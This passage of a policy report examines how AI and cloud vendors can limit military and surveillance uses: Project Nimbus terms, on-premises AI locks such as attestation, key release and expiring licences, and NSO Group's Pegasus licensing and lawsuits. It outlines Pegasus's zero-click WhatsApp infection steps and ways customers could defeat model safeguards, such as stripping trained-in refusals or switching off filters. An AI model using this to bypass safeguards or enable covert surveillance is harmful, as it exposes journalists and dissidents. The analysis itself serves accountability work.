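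Google's employees had already forced it out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Israeli officials considered the possibility of a boycott before they signed. When reporters asked whether Google and Amazon could shut down services, Zviel Ganz of the finance ministry's legal department said the ministry had considered such scenarios when it wrote the tender, according to Data Center Dynamics. The terms bar both companies from stopping services or denying them to particular government bodies, as Breese (2026) recounts in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. The second provision would forbid what Microsoft did when it cut off a single unit.

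In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire, an Indian news site that republished the investigation, reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the companies are not allowed to suspend or revoke access.

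Google has said that the Israeli ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, but The Intercept reported in December 2024 that Nimbus ran on terms adjusted for the project. Even if Google is right, its statement is compatible with the leaked terms, because a ministry can agree not to use a service for surveillance while the company agrees not to cut the ministry off for doing so. Google would then have a claim for breach of contract, but the government could keep using the service throughout the dispute.

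According to Breese, Google has also said that its work for Israel is not aimed at secret or highly sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. That statement describes Google's intent and does not prohibit the customer from putting such material in the cloud. Journalists who saw the documents report that Nimbus was designed to hold data from Israel's security services and military as well as its civilian agencies. The Intercept reported in May 2025 that, before signing, Google had expected to have little insight into how Israel would use the service.

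Microsoft was free to suspend service in 2025 partly because it had lost the 2021 tender. The Guardian's sources said Microsoft's bid had suffered because the company refused some of Israel's demands. Microsoft describes its relationship with the defence ministry as a standard commercial one, so its ordinary terms, including the right to suspend, still applied. If it had won, it might have had to make the same promise as Google and Amazon.

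The promise does not bind the US government. If the government imposed sanctions or export rules that prohibited the service, Google and Amazon would have to obey them, whatever they had agreed with Israel. A dispute over the companies' own ethical policies would not release them from the agreement, and the leaked documents reportedly show that they could face financial penalties and a lawsuit if they cut Israel off.

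### Payments that signal a foreign data order

A second reported term concerns foreign courts and police. American and European authorities can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and can often forbid it from telling the customer. Israel wanted to know whenever this happened to its data.

Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, describe a "winking mechanism" set out in leaked documents. By their account, a company that hands over Israeli data under a secret order pays the Israeli government a sum based on the telephone dialling code of the country that issued the order. An American order (code 1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels, and an Italian order (code 39) would mean 3,900. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025) also describes the payments as a way of identifying the country. If the order prevents the company from identifying the country,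 the company must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and no such payment has become public. The denials don't settle whether the clause is in the contract, because a company could sign such a term and never use it. If an American judge had forbidden disclosure, the payment would arguably break the judge's order, since its only purpose is to disclose. Google or Amazon would then have to choose between contempt of an American court and breach of an Israeli contract, and as American companies they would probably obey the court.

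The arrangement matters for use restrictions because it would weaken government investigations, and governments have powers that vendors lack. If a European prosecutor investigating war crimes secretly obtained part of an Israeli archive from a Google data centre, Israel would learn which country was investigating from a payment of a few thousand shekels. It could then move or delete the rest of the archive before the prosecutor asked for it.

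### The photographs in Amazon's cloud

In November 2026 the Guardian reported on a use of Amazon's cloud that resembles the Microsoft case. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises the Guardian's account, which cites leaked documents and military sources. According to these sources, the army sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024 because it wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project. The department that uploaded the photographs keeps a large database of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Soldiers took many of the photographs at checkpoints, including some of people displaced by airstrikes.

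The department reportedly notified Amazon of the upload. If so, Amazon had information that Microsoft says it lacked, though the department may have given notice of a large transfer without explaining who was in the pictures. An AWS spokesperson told the Guardian that the company has no "visibility" into customers' workloads in its cloud and respects their privacy. That claim is too broad if taken literally, because Amazon must meter Rekognition to charge for it and would at least know how many images the account had processed. The spokesperson presumably meant that Amazon doesn't look at the images or know their purpose.

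Amazon's public AI policy forbids customers from unlawfully tracking or identifying people. The army would say its checks were lawful military measures, but Palestinians and human rights groups would disagree. The reports describe the army using Rekognition to look for hostages as well as suspects, so some of its use may have had a purpose few people would object to. If the leaked Nimbus terms apply to this work, Amazon could not suspend the account even if it concluded that the army had broken the policy.

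More than two years passed between the upload and the news report. By then the army would already have had the results of any matching, so a suspension would have affected only future work. As with Microsoft, the public learned about the project from journalists with leaked documents.

Vendors have some influence over whether such leaks happen. Breese reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who objected to Nimbus, helped make Google reverse its position on gagging former staff. Liguori worked on a project about electricity grids, so she had no special knowledge of how Israel used the service. Google employees who do have that knowledge may hold Israeli clearances, and Israeli law would then restrict what they could say even if Google let them speak.

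### What the customer can do next

| | Microsoft's contract with the defence ministry | Project Nimbus (Google and Amazon) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Microsoft's standard commercial terms | Terms that Israel set in its tender |
| Who exposed the disputed use | Journalists, with leaked documents and inside sources | Journalists, with leaked documents and military sources |
| What the company could check | Storage and AI usage, finances, emails and messages | Similar records in principle; Amazon says it has no visibility into workloads |
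| Power to suspend | Yes, and Microsoft used it for specified services | None, according to the leaked terms |
| Customer's likely response to an objection | Move the data to another provider | Keep using the service |

Israel has a reasonable case for the no-suspension term, because any government would want protection against a sudden withdrawal of its cloud services. Nimbus serves bodies such as the land authority as well as the army. A state that has moved its records to a foreign company's cloud cannot easily go back to running its own servers at a month's notice, and its citizens would suffer if the company withdrew because of a protest at its headquarters.

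But Israel could protect its land records without a promise that also covers military surveillance. A contract could forbid the company to interrupt civilian services and still let it suspend service to a military unit for specified abuses, after notice and perhaps a ruling by an arbitrator. Microsoft's suspension shows that a cloud company can cut off a few subscriptions and keep the rest running. The Shin Bet's lost recordings are a reason to require the company to hand over evidence before it stops the service. Israel wanted the companies to have no say at all, and it had five large bidders to choose from.

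That competition also limits what Microsoft can achieve alone. If Unit 8200 did take its archive to Amazon, it moved from a vendor that could suspend it to one that had reportedly signed away the right to do so. A suspension still imposes a penalty, because moving is expensive when analysts have to rebuild software that depends on one company's tools. That penalty would be harder to avoid if the large cloud companies all kept the right to suspend military customers, but each gains a sale by giving it up.

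Nimbus may come up for extension around 2028, when its initial term ends. The companies could then ask for the right to suspend service, if the contract lets them renegotiate or leave. Israel would probably resist after what happened at Microsoft. The Jerusalem Post reports that the country's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned in November 2026 about relying on foreign AI companies and stressed the need for independent data centres. A state can still buy a foreign vendor's model and run it in its own data centres, but the vendor may then be unable to shut the model off or check its use through billing records.

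## AI sold for the customer's own data centre: sealed machines, local filters and expiring licences

Microsoft could suspend services to Unit 8200 because the unit's recordings and tools were in Microsoft's own data centres. But Microsoft also sells AI that runs in the customer's building with no outside connection, as do Google and the French company Mistral AI. Before delivering such a product, a vendor can build in locks that control which software runs, on which machines and until when, but these locks reveal little about why the customer is using it.

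### What is on sale, and on what terms

Google describes its air-gapped system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The Pentagon's IT agency has provisionally authorised services on it for secret information, according to Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A customer may operate much of the system itself, but not Gemini. Google's terms, last changed in April 2026, allow the large generative models only on a system that Google operates. The customer can send requests and receive answers, but gets no licence to the model and may not download any part of it. Google's operators therefore work close to the model, as OpenAI's engineers do at the Pentagon, though in a building that the customer guards.

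Google's prohibited-use policy still applies, but the product terms let Google suspend a customer immediately only for certain breaches, such as copying the model, building a competing product or offering the service to children. For surveillance or weapons work, Google would have to rely on its main contract with the customer. The terms also let Google switch off safety filters on the customer's instructions, in which case the customer is solely responsible for the output.

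The same terms require the customer to keep access logs, lock the rooms and register visitors. These duties protect Google's model from theft. The terms do not require a record of what the customer's staff ask the model, and they give Google no right to read the requests.

In February 2026, Microsoft began letting customers run Azure Local, a version of its Azure cloud for their own machines, without any link to Microsoft. Phillips (2026), in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*, announced this option and said that "qualified customers" could add large AI models through a product called Foundry Local. Microsoft must approve each customer before it can run disconnected. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, called the requirements burdensome, partly because customers must justify their need to Microsoft.

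Microsoft learns very little after installation. The site itself sends no metadata, according to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, and an air-gapped customer must export its own logs to get support. Microsoft charges by processor core, so the bill shows the system's size but not what it is used for. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes access keys, sign-in checks and encrypted traffic, but no content filter or use policy. Customers can also load their own models, and the main restrictions may then be those in the model developer's licence.

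Microsoft has sold narrower AI tools for offline use for longer. These "disconnected containers" are packaged programs that transcribe speech, translate text or read documents on the customer's computers. Microsoft asks each applicant what it will use them for and takes up to ten business days to decide. A military unit that wanted to process intercepted phone calls would need tools much like these. Each container saves its usage totals to the customer's disk, so the unit, rather than Microsoft, would hold usage records like those that helped Microsoft confirm the Guardian's story. Microsoft would still have some idea of the scale, because customers pay in advance for yearly plans.

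Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) require customers on Mistral's infrastructure to follow its usage policy, but the company's *Usage Policy* does not apply to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. A customer that moves to its own servers is therefore no longer bound by the policy, though the law and any restrictions in its contract still apply.

Mistral AI requires customers who run its products on their own machines to report a usage count every quarter. It may also audit them once a year, on ten business days' notice, with access to their premises and computer systems. The audits check whether the customer is keeping to the agreement, probably mainly whether it has paid for what it used. The usage policy would give the auditors no grounds to object if they found a programme to track journalists.

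Mistral's contract with the French armed forces may differ from these standard terms. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces signed a cooperation protocol with Mistral in March 2025 through AMIAD, its defence AI agency. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, according to Army Recognition. Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that it also covers bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral said its technology would run entirely on France's own systems, not on foreign or commercial clouds, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. It is unclear whether the contract forbids any particular use.

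The work goes beyond office software. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics and embedded systems, which are computers built into equipment. OpenAI keeps its models off such equipment at the Pentagon and cites this as a safeguard against autonomous weapons.

| Product | Does the vendor's use policy apply? | Who runs the filters? | What can the vendor inspect? |
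|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Google's air-gapped racks | Yes | Google, which may switch them off on the customer's instructions | No right to read requests in the product terms, though Google operates the system |
| Microsoft's Foundry Local, disconnected | Not stated in the product overview | Customer | Logs that the customer chooses to export |
| Microsoft's disconnected containers | Azure's terms, and Microsoft approves the use in advance | Customer | Usage totals stored on the customer's disk |
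| Mistral's models on the customer's machines | No | Customer | Quarterly usage counts and one audit a year |

### How a vendor locks a model it has handed over

A computer can store a file in encrypted form, but it normally has to decrypt the file to work with it, and an administrator can then copy it. Confidential computing prevents this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* quotes an industry definition of it as "the protection of data in use" inside special hardware that can prove what it is running. A vendor can use it to let customers run a model without being able to read it.

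NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out how this works on the company's chips. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. The vendor packages the program that runs the model and signs it. It also encrypts the weights and decides which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. A key server stores fingerprints of the approved software and settings. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
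3. The customer's machine starts the program inside protected memory, which the machine's own administrators cannot read.
4. The program asks for the key. The server replies with a random number, and the hardware returns a signed report that includes this number and the fingerprints of what is running. The fresh number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The server compares the report with its list. It refuses if it finds unexpected software, outdated evidence or a security feature that someone has switched off.
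6. If everything matches, the server sends the key into the protected memory, where the program decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The vendor can include its safety filter in the signed program. If the customer's engineers removed the filter, the program's fingerprint would change and the server would withhold the key. This check, which NVIDIA calls "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable", can enforce terms about which model, filter and machine the customer uses, but not terms about whose phone records the customer loads, because the signed report doesn't include that information.

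Whether limits hold depends largely on who controls the key server. Google sells a second on-premises version of Gemini that stays connected to the internet. According to Google, this version runs on one certified server, which the customer buys and installs before a Google technician sets up the Gemini software on site. The system must continually prove to Google that its software is intact. If contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the protected machines shut down until contact resumes. Google can presumably stop the model remotely by cutting off contact.

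A sealed network cannot contact Google, so the key server has to be inside it. The vendor cannot withdraw a key if the customer runs the server, but if the vendor's staff run it, the customer depends on outsiders for a system it bought to be independent. NVIDIA's design gives the job to a separate "key-release authority" that both sides trust. The authority's rules can cover expiry and revocation, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*. The vendor can set an expiry date before delivery, but someone would have to carry a revocation into the sealed network.

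Microsoft's offline containers already use licences that expire. The licence file is also the key to parts of the program, so a new version may not start with an old licence. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked for help on Microsoft's support forum after an air-gapped speech-to-text program warned that its licence would expire in three days. Microsoft did not need to reach the machine for this to happen. A vendor that suspects misuse can let the licence lapse, but it still needs a reason to suspect it.

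NVIDIA's design does not protect against physical attacks, according to its *Trust & Threat Model*, so an owner with physical access to the machines can weaken these locks.

### Filters and logs without a connection

On a sealed network, the filter has to run on the customer's own machines. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, an engineering design record, compares two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model. The smaller one missed 19 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 0.61 per cent of harmless ones. The larger one raised fewer false alarms but missed 38 per cent of harmful requests and was slower, so the engineers chose the smaller.

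With the smaller filter, a department sending 200,000 mostly harmless requests a day would get about 1,200 false alerts, which would take 40 hours to check at two minutes each. The customer's own employees would do the checking, so even a correct alert about an approved surveillance project would go to colleagues of the people who approved it.

The vendor can limit who gets the filter and what they use it for. Microsoft offers an offline version of its content filter only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and only for the use they choose when they register. Microsoft may later ask them to reconfirm that use. The arrangement covers the filter and relies on the customer's honesty, but it gives Microsoft a written statement that it could compare with other evidence.

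Logs could provide that evidence if the customer could not rewrite them. One method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it. If anyone changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, and an auditor who has kept a copy of the latest one can tell. Google advertises "immutable audit trails" for its air-gapped system as one of the features that help the customer detect attacks. SiliconANGLE also lists audit logging among the benefits for customers.

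These logs belong to the customer, though, and even if nobody can alter them, they are no use to a vendor that is not allowed to read them. Confidential computing does not change this, because it protects each side from the other. In NVIDIA's scheme, the customer cannot see the model's weights, and the model provider cannot access the customer's data or platform logs. The customer decides what the system records and how long to keep those records.

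An audit right would fill the gap, but a vendor would need both a policy on use and a right to inspect, and the standard terms of Google and Mistral each include only one. Google has a policy on use but no right to read requests, while Mistral has a right to inspect but no policy on use. A vendor with both could let an auditor with a security clearance see only totals, such as how many requests the filter flagged for privacy and how many of those the customer's staff then allowed. The auditor could ask about a sudden jump without reading every request. A customer with secret programmes might still refuse, since even totals show when an operation is under way.

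### Limiting purpose by limiting what the system can do

The defence analyst who wants to match two files of phone locations would pass every check described so far, because she is using the approved model and filter on the approved machine before the licence expires. The filter might flag the coordinates, but her department has authorised the search.

A vendor can indirectly limit what customers use a model for by selling a narrow application instead of a general model. It could put the application inside the signed program, for example one that only answers questions about aircraft maintenance manuals, and the key server would block the model from running with anything else. Microsoft's speech containers are similarly narrow, since they can only turn speech into text. That rules out many uses but not surveillance, because a transcript of an intercepted call looks like any other transcript.

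The licence could also set a quota on how many words the model processes. Suppose 500 officials each put 40,000 words of office work through a model every day, or 20 million words in total. Reading 4,000 words about each of a million people would take four billion words, which is 200 days of the department's normal use. If the vendor sized the quota for office work and the signed program stopped at the limit, mass surveillance would use up the allowance long before it finished, but a search for one suspect would use very little of it.

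Vendors have a commercial reason not to track usage. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* offered Gemini on the customer's premises for a single licence fee per server, "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Dell was referring to price, but a flat fee also removes the vendor's reason to count usage, and usage counts were among the few clues Microsoft had about how its services were being used in Israel.

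Restrictions on who may use a product survive better offline than restrictions on what it may be used for. Microsoft forbids US police departments to use its Azure facial recognition services and may immediately suspend their access if they do. With an offline product, it could apply the same ban by refusing to approve police departments as customers, but it would have to trust approved customers not to run searches for the police.

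### Why a lock that works can lose the sale

Vendors are monitoring use of their strongest models more closely in the cloud. On its cloud, Google logs all prompts and responses for the most advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models for up to 30 days, unless the developer approves an exemption. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 there must share this data with Anthropic so it can look for abuse.

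Some of the largest customers object to monitoring. Anthropic changed its policy in June 2026 so that it could keep customers' data from Fable to check for misuse. By September several companies were limiting which models their staff could use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. The companies fear that their trade secrets could end up in training data, although Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that some had demanded new guarantees or stopped using the models. A vendor that monitors everyone to catch a few abusers therefore also loses honest customers. Resellers offer those customers an alternative. Cirrascale, a cloud company, advertises connected or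 fully air-gapped Gemini under the slogan "Gemini, On Your Terms".

Governments often worry more that a foreign supplier might cut them off. France describes its work with Mistral as a matter of technological sovereignty. Phillips quotes the head of the telecoms company Proximus in Luxembourg as calling digital sovereignty "a strategic necessity" for the country. American companies have responded with products that put more of the system under European control, but Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* notes that Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud still belongs to an American company.

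Recent events give these governments reason to worry. President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Claude in a single afternoon, after a dispute over two contract terms. Microsoft had good grounds for suspending Unit 8200, but the suspension also showed that an American company can cut off services to a foreign military. Washington could also force a company to do this through sanctions or export rules.

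The locks that enforce use restrictions would also enforce a government's order to cut off a customer. Suppose a European interior ministry runs an American model on its own servers, and in late March the US government forbids the vendor to supply it. If the model has to contact the vendor every 30 minutes, the ministry loses it that day. If the licence runs to the end of December, the ministry has nine months to find a replacement. If there is no expiry date, the ministry can keep the model indefinitely, though without updates. Suppose instead that the vendor discovers in March that the ministry is using the model to track journalists. Under the same three arrangements, the vendor could stop the ministry that day, in nine months or not at all.

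When a licence expires, the software stops working whether the refusal to renew was justified or political. A buyer that fears a political refusal will therefore want the longest licence it can get, even if it intends to respect every restriction. As a compromise, a neutral body could renew the licence unless it finds a breach. That body would need access to secret logs and the trust of both governments, and American law might still forbid the vendor to cooperate.

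A vendor that insists on a short licence also has competitors. Mistral is subject to French law, and its standard usage policy does not apply to models running on a customer's machines. France said it chose Mistral for national control, and there is no evidence that the absence of that policy influenced the decision. But a French ministry that wanted to avoid both foreign control and a list of forbidden uses could do so by choosing Mistral. It could also download open weights, which never expire and whose trained-in refusals its engineers could remove.

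## NSO Group: spyware licensed to governments for crime and terrorism only

Police forces and intelligence agencies were buying software with limits on what they could use it for years before they bought AI models. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which secretly takes control of mobile phones. NSO says it licenses Pegasus only to government agencies, and only for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Like a ban on mass surveillance, this limit applies to why the customer uses the software, and these customers work in secret.

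NSO had more power over its customers than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. Claude would have kept running on the classified network if Anthropic had withdrawn. Pegasus relies on flaws that phone and app makers keep fixing, so customers need NSO to keep finding new ones. NSO can therefore cut a customer off, and it says it has done so several times.

### How Pegasus gets into a phone

NSO's head of research testified in September 2024 that Pegasus could still secretly collect a target's location, calls and plans, turn on the microphone and camera, and take screenshots, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). Pegasus works on the phone itself, so it can also read WhatsApp messages, which are encrypted only in transit between phones.

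In 2019 NSO's customers reached about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp. The court described the method in its *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). In simplified form:

1. NSO took WhatsApp's app apart to learn how it worked and built a modified version, called the WhatsApp Installation Server.
2. This server contacted the target's phone through WhatsApp's own servers, as an ordinary app would.
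3. Its messages made the phone send back details of its operating system and memory, which an ordinary user cannot obtain.
4. The server then sent a file that led to the installation of Pegasus.

The target did not have to click on anything. After WhatsApp fixed the flaw, NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three such methods and said NSO introduced another each time one stopped working, even after WhatsApp had sued.

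### The licence and the export permit

Two safeguards are supposed to limit Pegasus to its permitted purpose. NSO vets each agency before selling to it, and can suspend or end the service if the agency misuses the spyware. Israel's Ministry of Defence must also license each sale, as it does for weapons.

Most public information about NSO's enforcement comes from NSO itself. According to TechCrunch, the company said in 2021 that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, and estimated the lost revenue at more than $100 million. That averages more than $20 million per customer, so NSO had a strong financial reason not to look for breaches. It also said it had ended dealings with five customers over human rights concerns. Since NSO keeps its customer list secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it cut off most abusers or only those whom journalists had already exposed.

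NSO's January 2026 report no longer gave the number of customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or cut off, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). The report promoted NSO's part in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort led by Britain and France to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Civil society groups accused spyware companies of using the process to clean up their reputations, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*.

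Israeli officials license a sale in advance by approving the country and the agency, and the buyer signs a certificate promising to use the product only for the permitted purposes. In December 2021 the defence ministry tightened the certificate, defining serious crimes as those punishable by at least six years in prison and specifying that criticising a government is not in itself terrorism. A month earlier, Israeli newspapers had reported that the ministry had cut its list of approved countries for cyber exports from 102 to 37.

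The shorter list is easier to enforce than the certificate because an official only needs to know who the buyer is. The certificate defines the forbidden use more clearly, but to enforce it the ministry would have to find out whom the buyer was spying on. A list of countries also does not prevent abuse in a country that looks safe, such as Poland, which was a member of the European Union when its government used Pegasus on the opposition.

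Israel has diplomatic and commercial reasons to approve sales, so it is not a fully independent regulator. Its own police have also been accused of misuse. In January 2026 the State Comptroller confirmed press findings that the police had used spyware without approval, according to *Pegasus*, a collection of stories from the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

### What researchers found on people's phones

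Much of the evidence of misuse comes from the phones of people who suspected a government was watching them. Researchers at Amnesty International and at the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, copy a phone's internal records and search them for traces of earlier infections, such as the names of programs that ran or the addresses of servers the phone contacted. In 2021 Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were on a leaked list of possible targets and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37.

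Such a test can show that Pegasus reached a phone, and often when, but it rarely proves which agency was responsible. The tests also can't show how often customers break the licence, because researchers choose people who are likely to be victims, and terrorism suspects do not usually give their phones to Amnesty.

*Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that someone used Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 against the journalist Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, says the attacks became more frequent in the days before major investigations came out. That timing is hard to explain as a search for terrorists. The journalists did not have proof of who had ordered the attacks, and asked a US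 court to make NSO name the client.

Researchers have documented governments targeting individuals in the United Arab Emirates, Hungary, Mexico and India, according to SC Media. TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor's Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* reports that Amnesty found Pegasus had been used against Serbian journalists as late as February 2025, more than three years after Israel tightened its export rules. In 2026 the Citizen Lab alleged that Pegasus had infected the phone of a former EU lawmaker who had investigated spyware abuse.

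Poland offers a different kind of evidence, because its new government can open its predecessor's files. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that prosecutors said this week they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged that a former national prosecutor had asked for surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, and received weekly reports on his private conversations, including some covered by legal privilege. Żurek also named the deputy prime minister and two members of Prime Minister Tusk's family as targets. The accusations come from political opponents of the previous government, and the courts have not yet tested them. If they are true, Polish officials knowingly and easily used Pegasus in ways the licence forbade.

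### What NSO could see

In 2024 an NSO spokesman said that only its clients operate Pegasus and that NSO's employees have no access to the intelligence it gathers. NSO has also said that the system keeps a log, which a customer must hand over if the company investigates a complaint. By this account, NSO learns about a target only after someone has complained. But Pegasus is designed to leave few traces, so a target is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

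Others say NSO sees more. In its lawsuit, WhatsApp argued that NSO operated the spyware itself and that a customer did little more than supply a phone number. Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show it "operates the delivery and relay infrastructure and monitors customer systems". On 2 December, Tusk said that NSO "had full access" to the information Polish agencies had collected. NSO did not respond to requests for comment on his claim.

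Amnesty's claim is the more useful one because it is narrower and rests on NSO's documents. A company can run the servers that deliver spyware, and check that a customer's system is working, without reading the stolen messages. Tusk published no evidence that NSO did read them. But a server needs a phone number, or some other address, to infect a phone. If NSO ran those servers, it could have compared the numbers with a list of journalists or opposition politicians, or at least built software to do so automatically.

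NSO has long claimed to have one control of this kind, a block on using Pegasus against American phone numbers. In 2021 customers nevertheless used Pegasus against US officials abroad, who reportedly had foreign numbers. A block based on numbers costs little to run and doesn't require anyone to read messages or judge a customer's motives, but it doesn't protect people who switch to a foreign number.

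NSO had reasons to prefer not knowing whom its customers targeted. Intelligence agencies do not want a foreign company to know their targets, and knowing them exposes the company to more lawsuits over what its customers do. In 2025 Amnesty found evidence suggesting that Intellexa, maker of the rival spyware Predator, had kept the ability to enter its customers' systems remotely. Intellexa, like NSO, had denied having access. No independent auditor checks what either company can see, so governments and victims have to rely on the companies' word or on leaks.

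### The WhatsApp lawsuit

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in California in October 2019, and the case led to the main court judgment against the company. Judge Phyllis Hamilton did not have to decide who ran Pegasus from day to day. NSO argued that its government clients had obtained the data, but Hamilton replied that US computer crime law also makes those who conspire in an offence liable, so NSO could not avoid liability by leaving the operation to its clients.

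| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Hamilton finds NSO liable for breaking US and Californian computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service |
| May 2025 | A jury awards WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages |
| October 2025 | Hamilton cuts the punitive damages to $4,002,471 and grants an injunction |
| December 2025 | She refuses to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, apart from a pause of up to 45 days |
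| October 2026 | She refuses to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction |

Hamilton had ordered NSO to produce the code of Pegasus, but the company made it available only to Israeli citizens in Israel. It suggested that WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers or apply for an Israeli export licence to use the code in the United States. NSO was therefore using export rules meant to restrain its customers as a reason not to show a court how its product worked. Hamilton called the arrangement "simply impracticable" and, as a sanction, treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's Californian servers.

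The jury's punitive award was 376 times the compensation. Judge Hamilton concluded that precedent capped it at nine times unless NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious", and that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to make that finding. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO says it gave up more than twenty times that amount in revenue when it disconnected five customers.

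NSO's licence terms did not affect this result. Hamilton kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, and in granting the injunction she treated them as 1,400 people "about whom nothing is known". An attack on a real terrorist through WhatsApp's servers would have broken the same rules. Those rules included use restrictions in WhatsApp's terms of service, which forbid users to take the app apart or send harmful code. WhatsApp could enforce its terms because the attack passed through machines it controlled, where it could detect the activity and measure the cost of dealing with it.

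People who said Pegasus had been used against them had less success suing NSO. US courts dismissed suits by the Salvadoran journalists, by the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean, holding that the cases belonged elsewhere or that the courts lacked jurisdiction over NSO. An appeals court revived the journalists' case, but the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The licence was meant to protect these people, but they were not parties to it.

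### An injunction that WhatsApp has to police

The injunction threatens NSO more than the damages do. It bars the company from developing, using or selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating WhatsApp accounts, without permission. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", because reading WhatsApp messages is one of the main features of Pegasus.

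Hamilton limited the order to WhatsApp, so it does not stop NSO from getting into phones by other routes. She also excluded foreign governments, which were not parties to the case. But *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the order requires NSO to delete the code that depends on WhatsApp and to disable its customers' access. Although a US court cannot easily tell a foreign intelligence agency what software to use, it can order a supplier to stop providing it, which works only because customers depend on NSO.

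The court removed two paragraphs that would have required NSO to notify everyone affected and certify that it was complying, so WhatsApp has to find any breach itself. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt and said it had disrupted new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links (*Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its evidence was a statement by one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts and had connections to servers he attributed to NSO.

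WhatsApp did not disclose exactly how he had made the connection, because NSO could have used the details to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that the evidence did not meet the "clear and convincing" standard for contempt, and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, who said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

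Krapiva's warning is too strong, since a judge can sometimes review sensitive evidence under seal and WhatsApp won the main case. But Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing its security methods. Spyware vendors constantly change their methods, so a company that reveals in court how it detected them may fail to detect them later. WhatsApp had less trouble proving the 2019 attacks, partly because NSO did not dispute sending messages through WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus.

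NSO has appealed the judgment and the injunction. In May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups asked the federal appeals court for the western states to keep the injunction in place (CPJ, 2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

### The US blacklist and NSO's new owners

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List of foreign companies that the government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm, and the department applied a "presumption of denial" to NSO, meaning that it would normally refuse one (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021). The department found that foreign governments had used NSO's spyware to target officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

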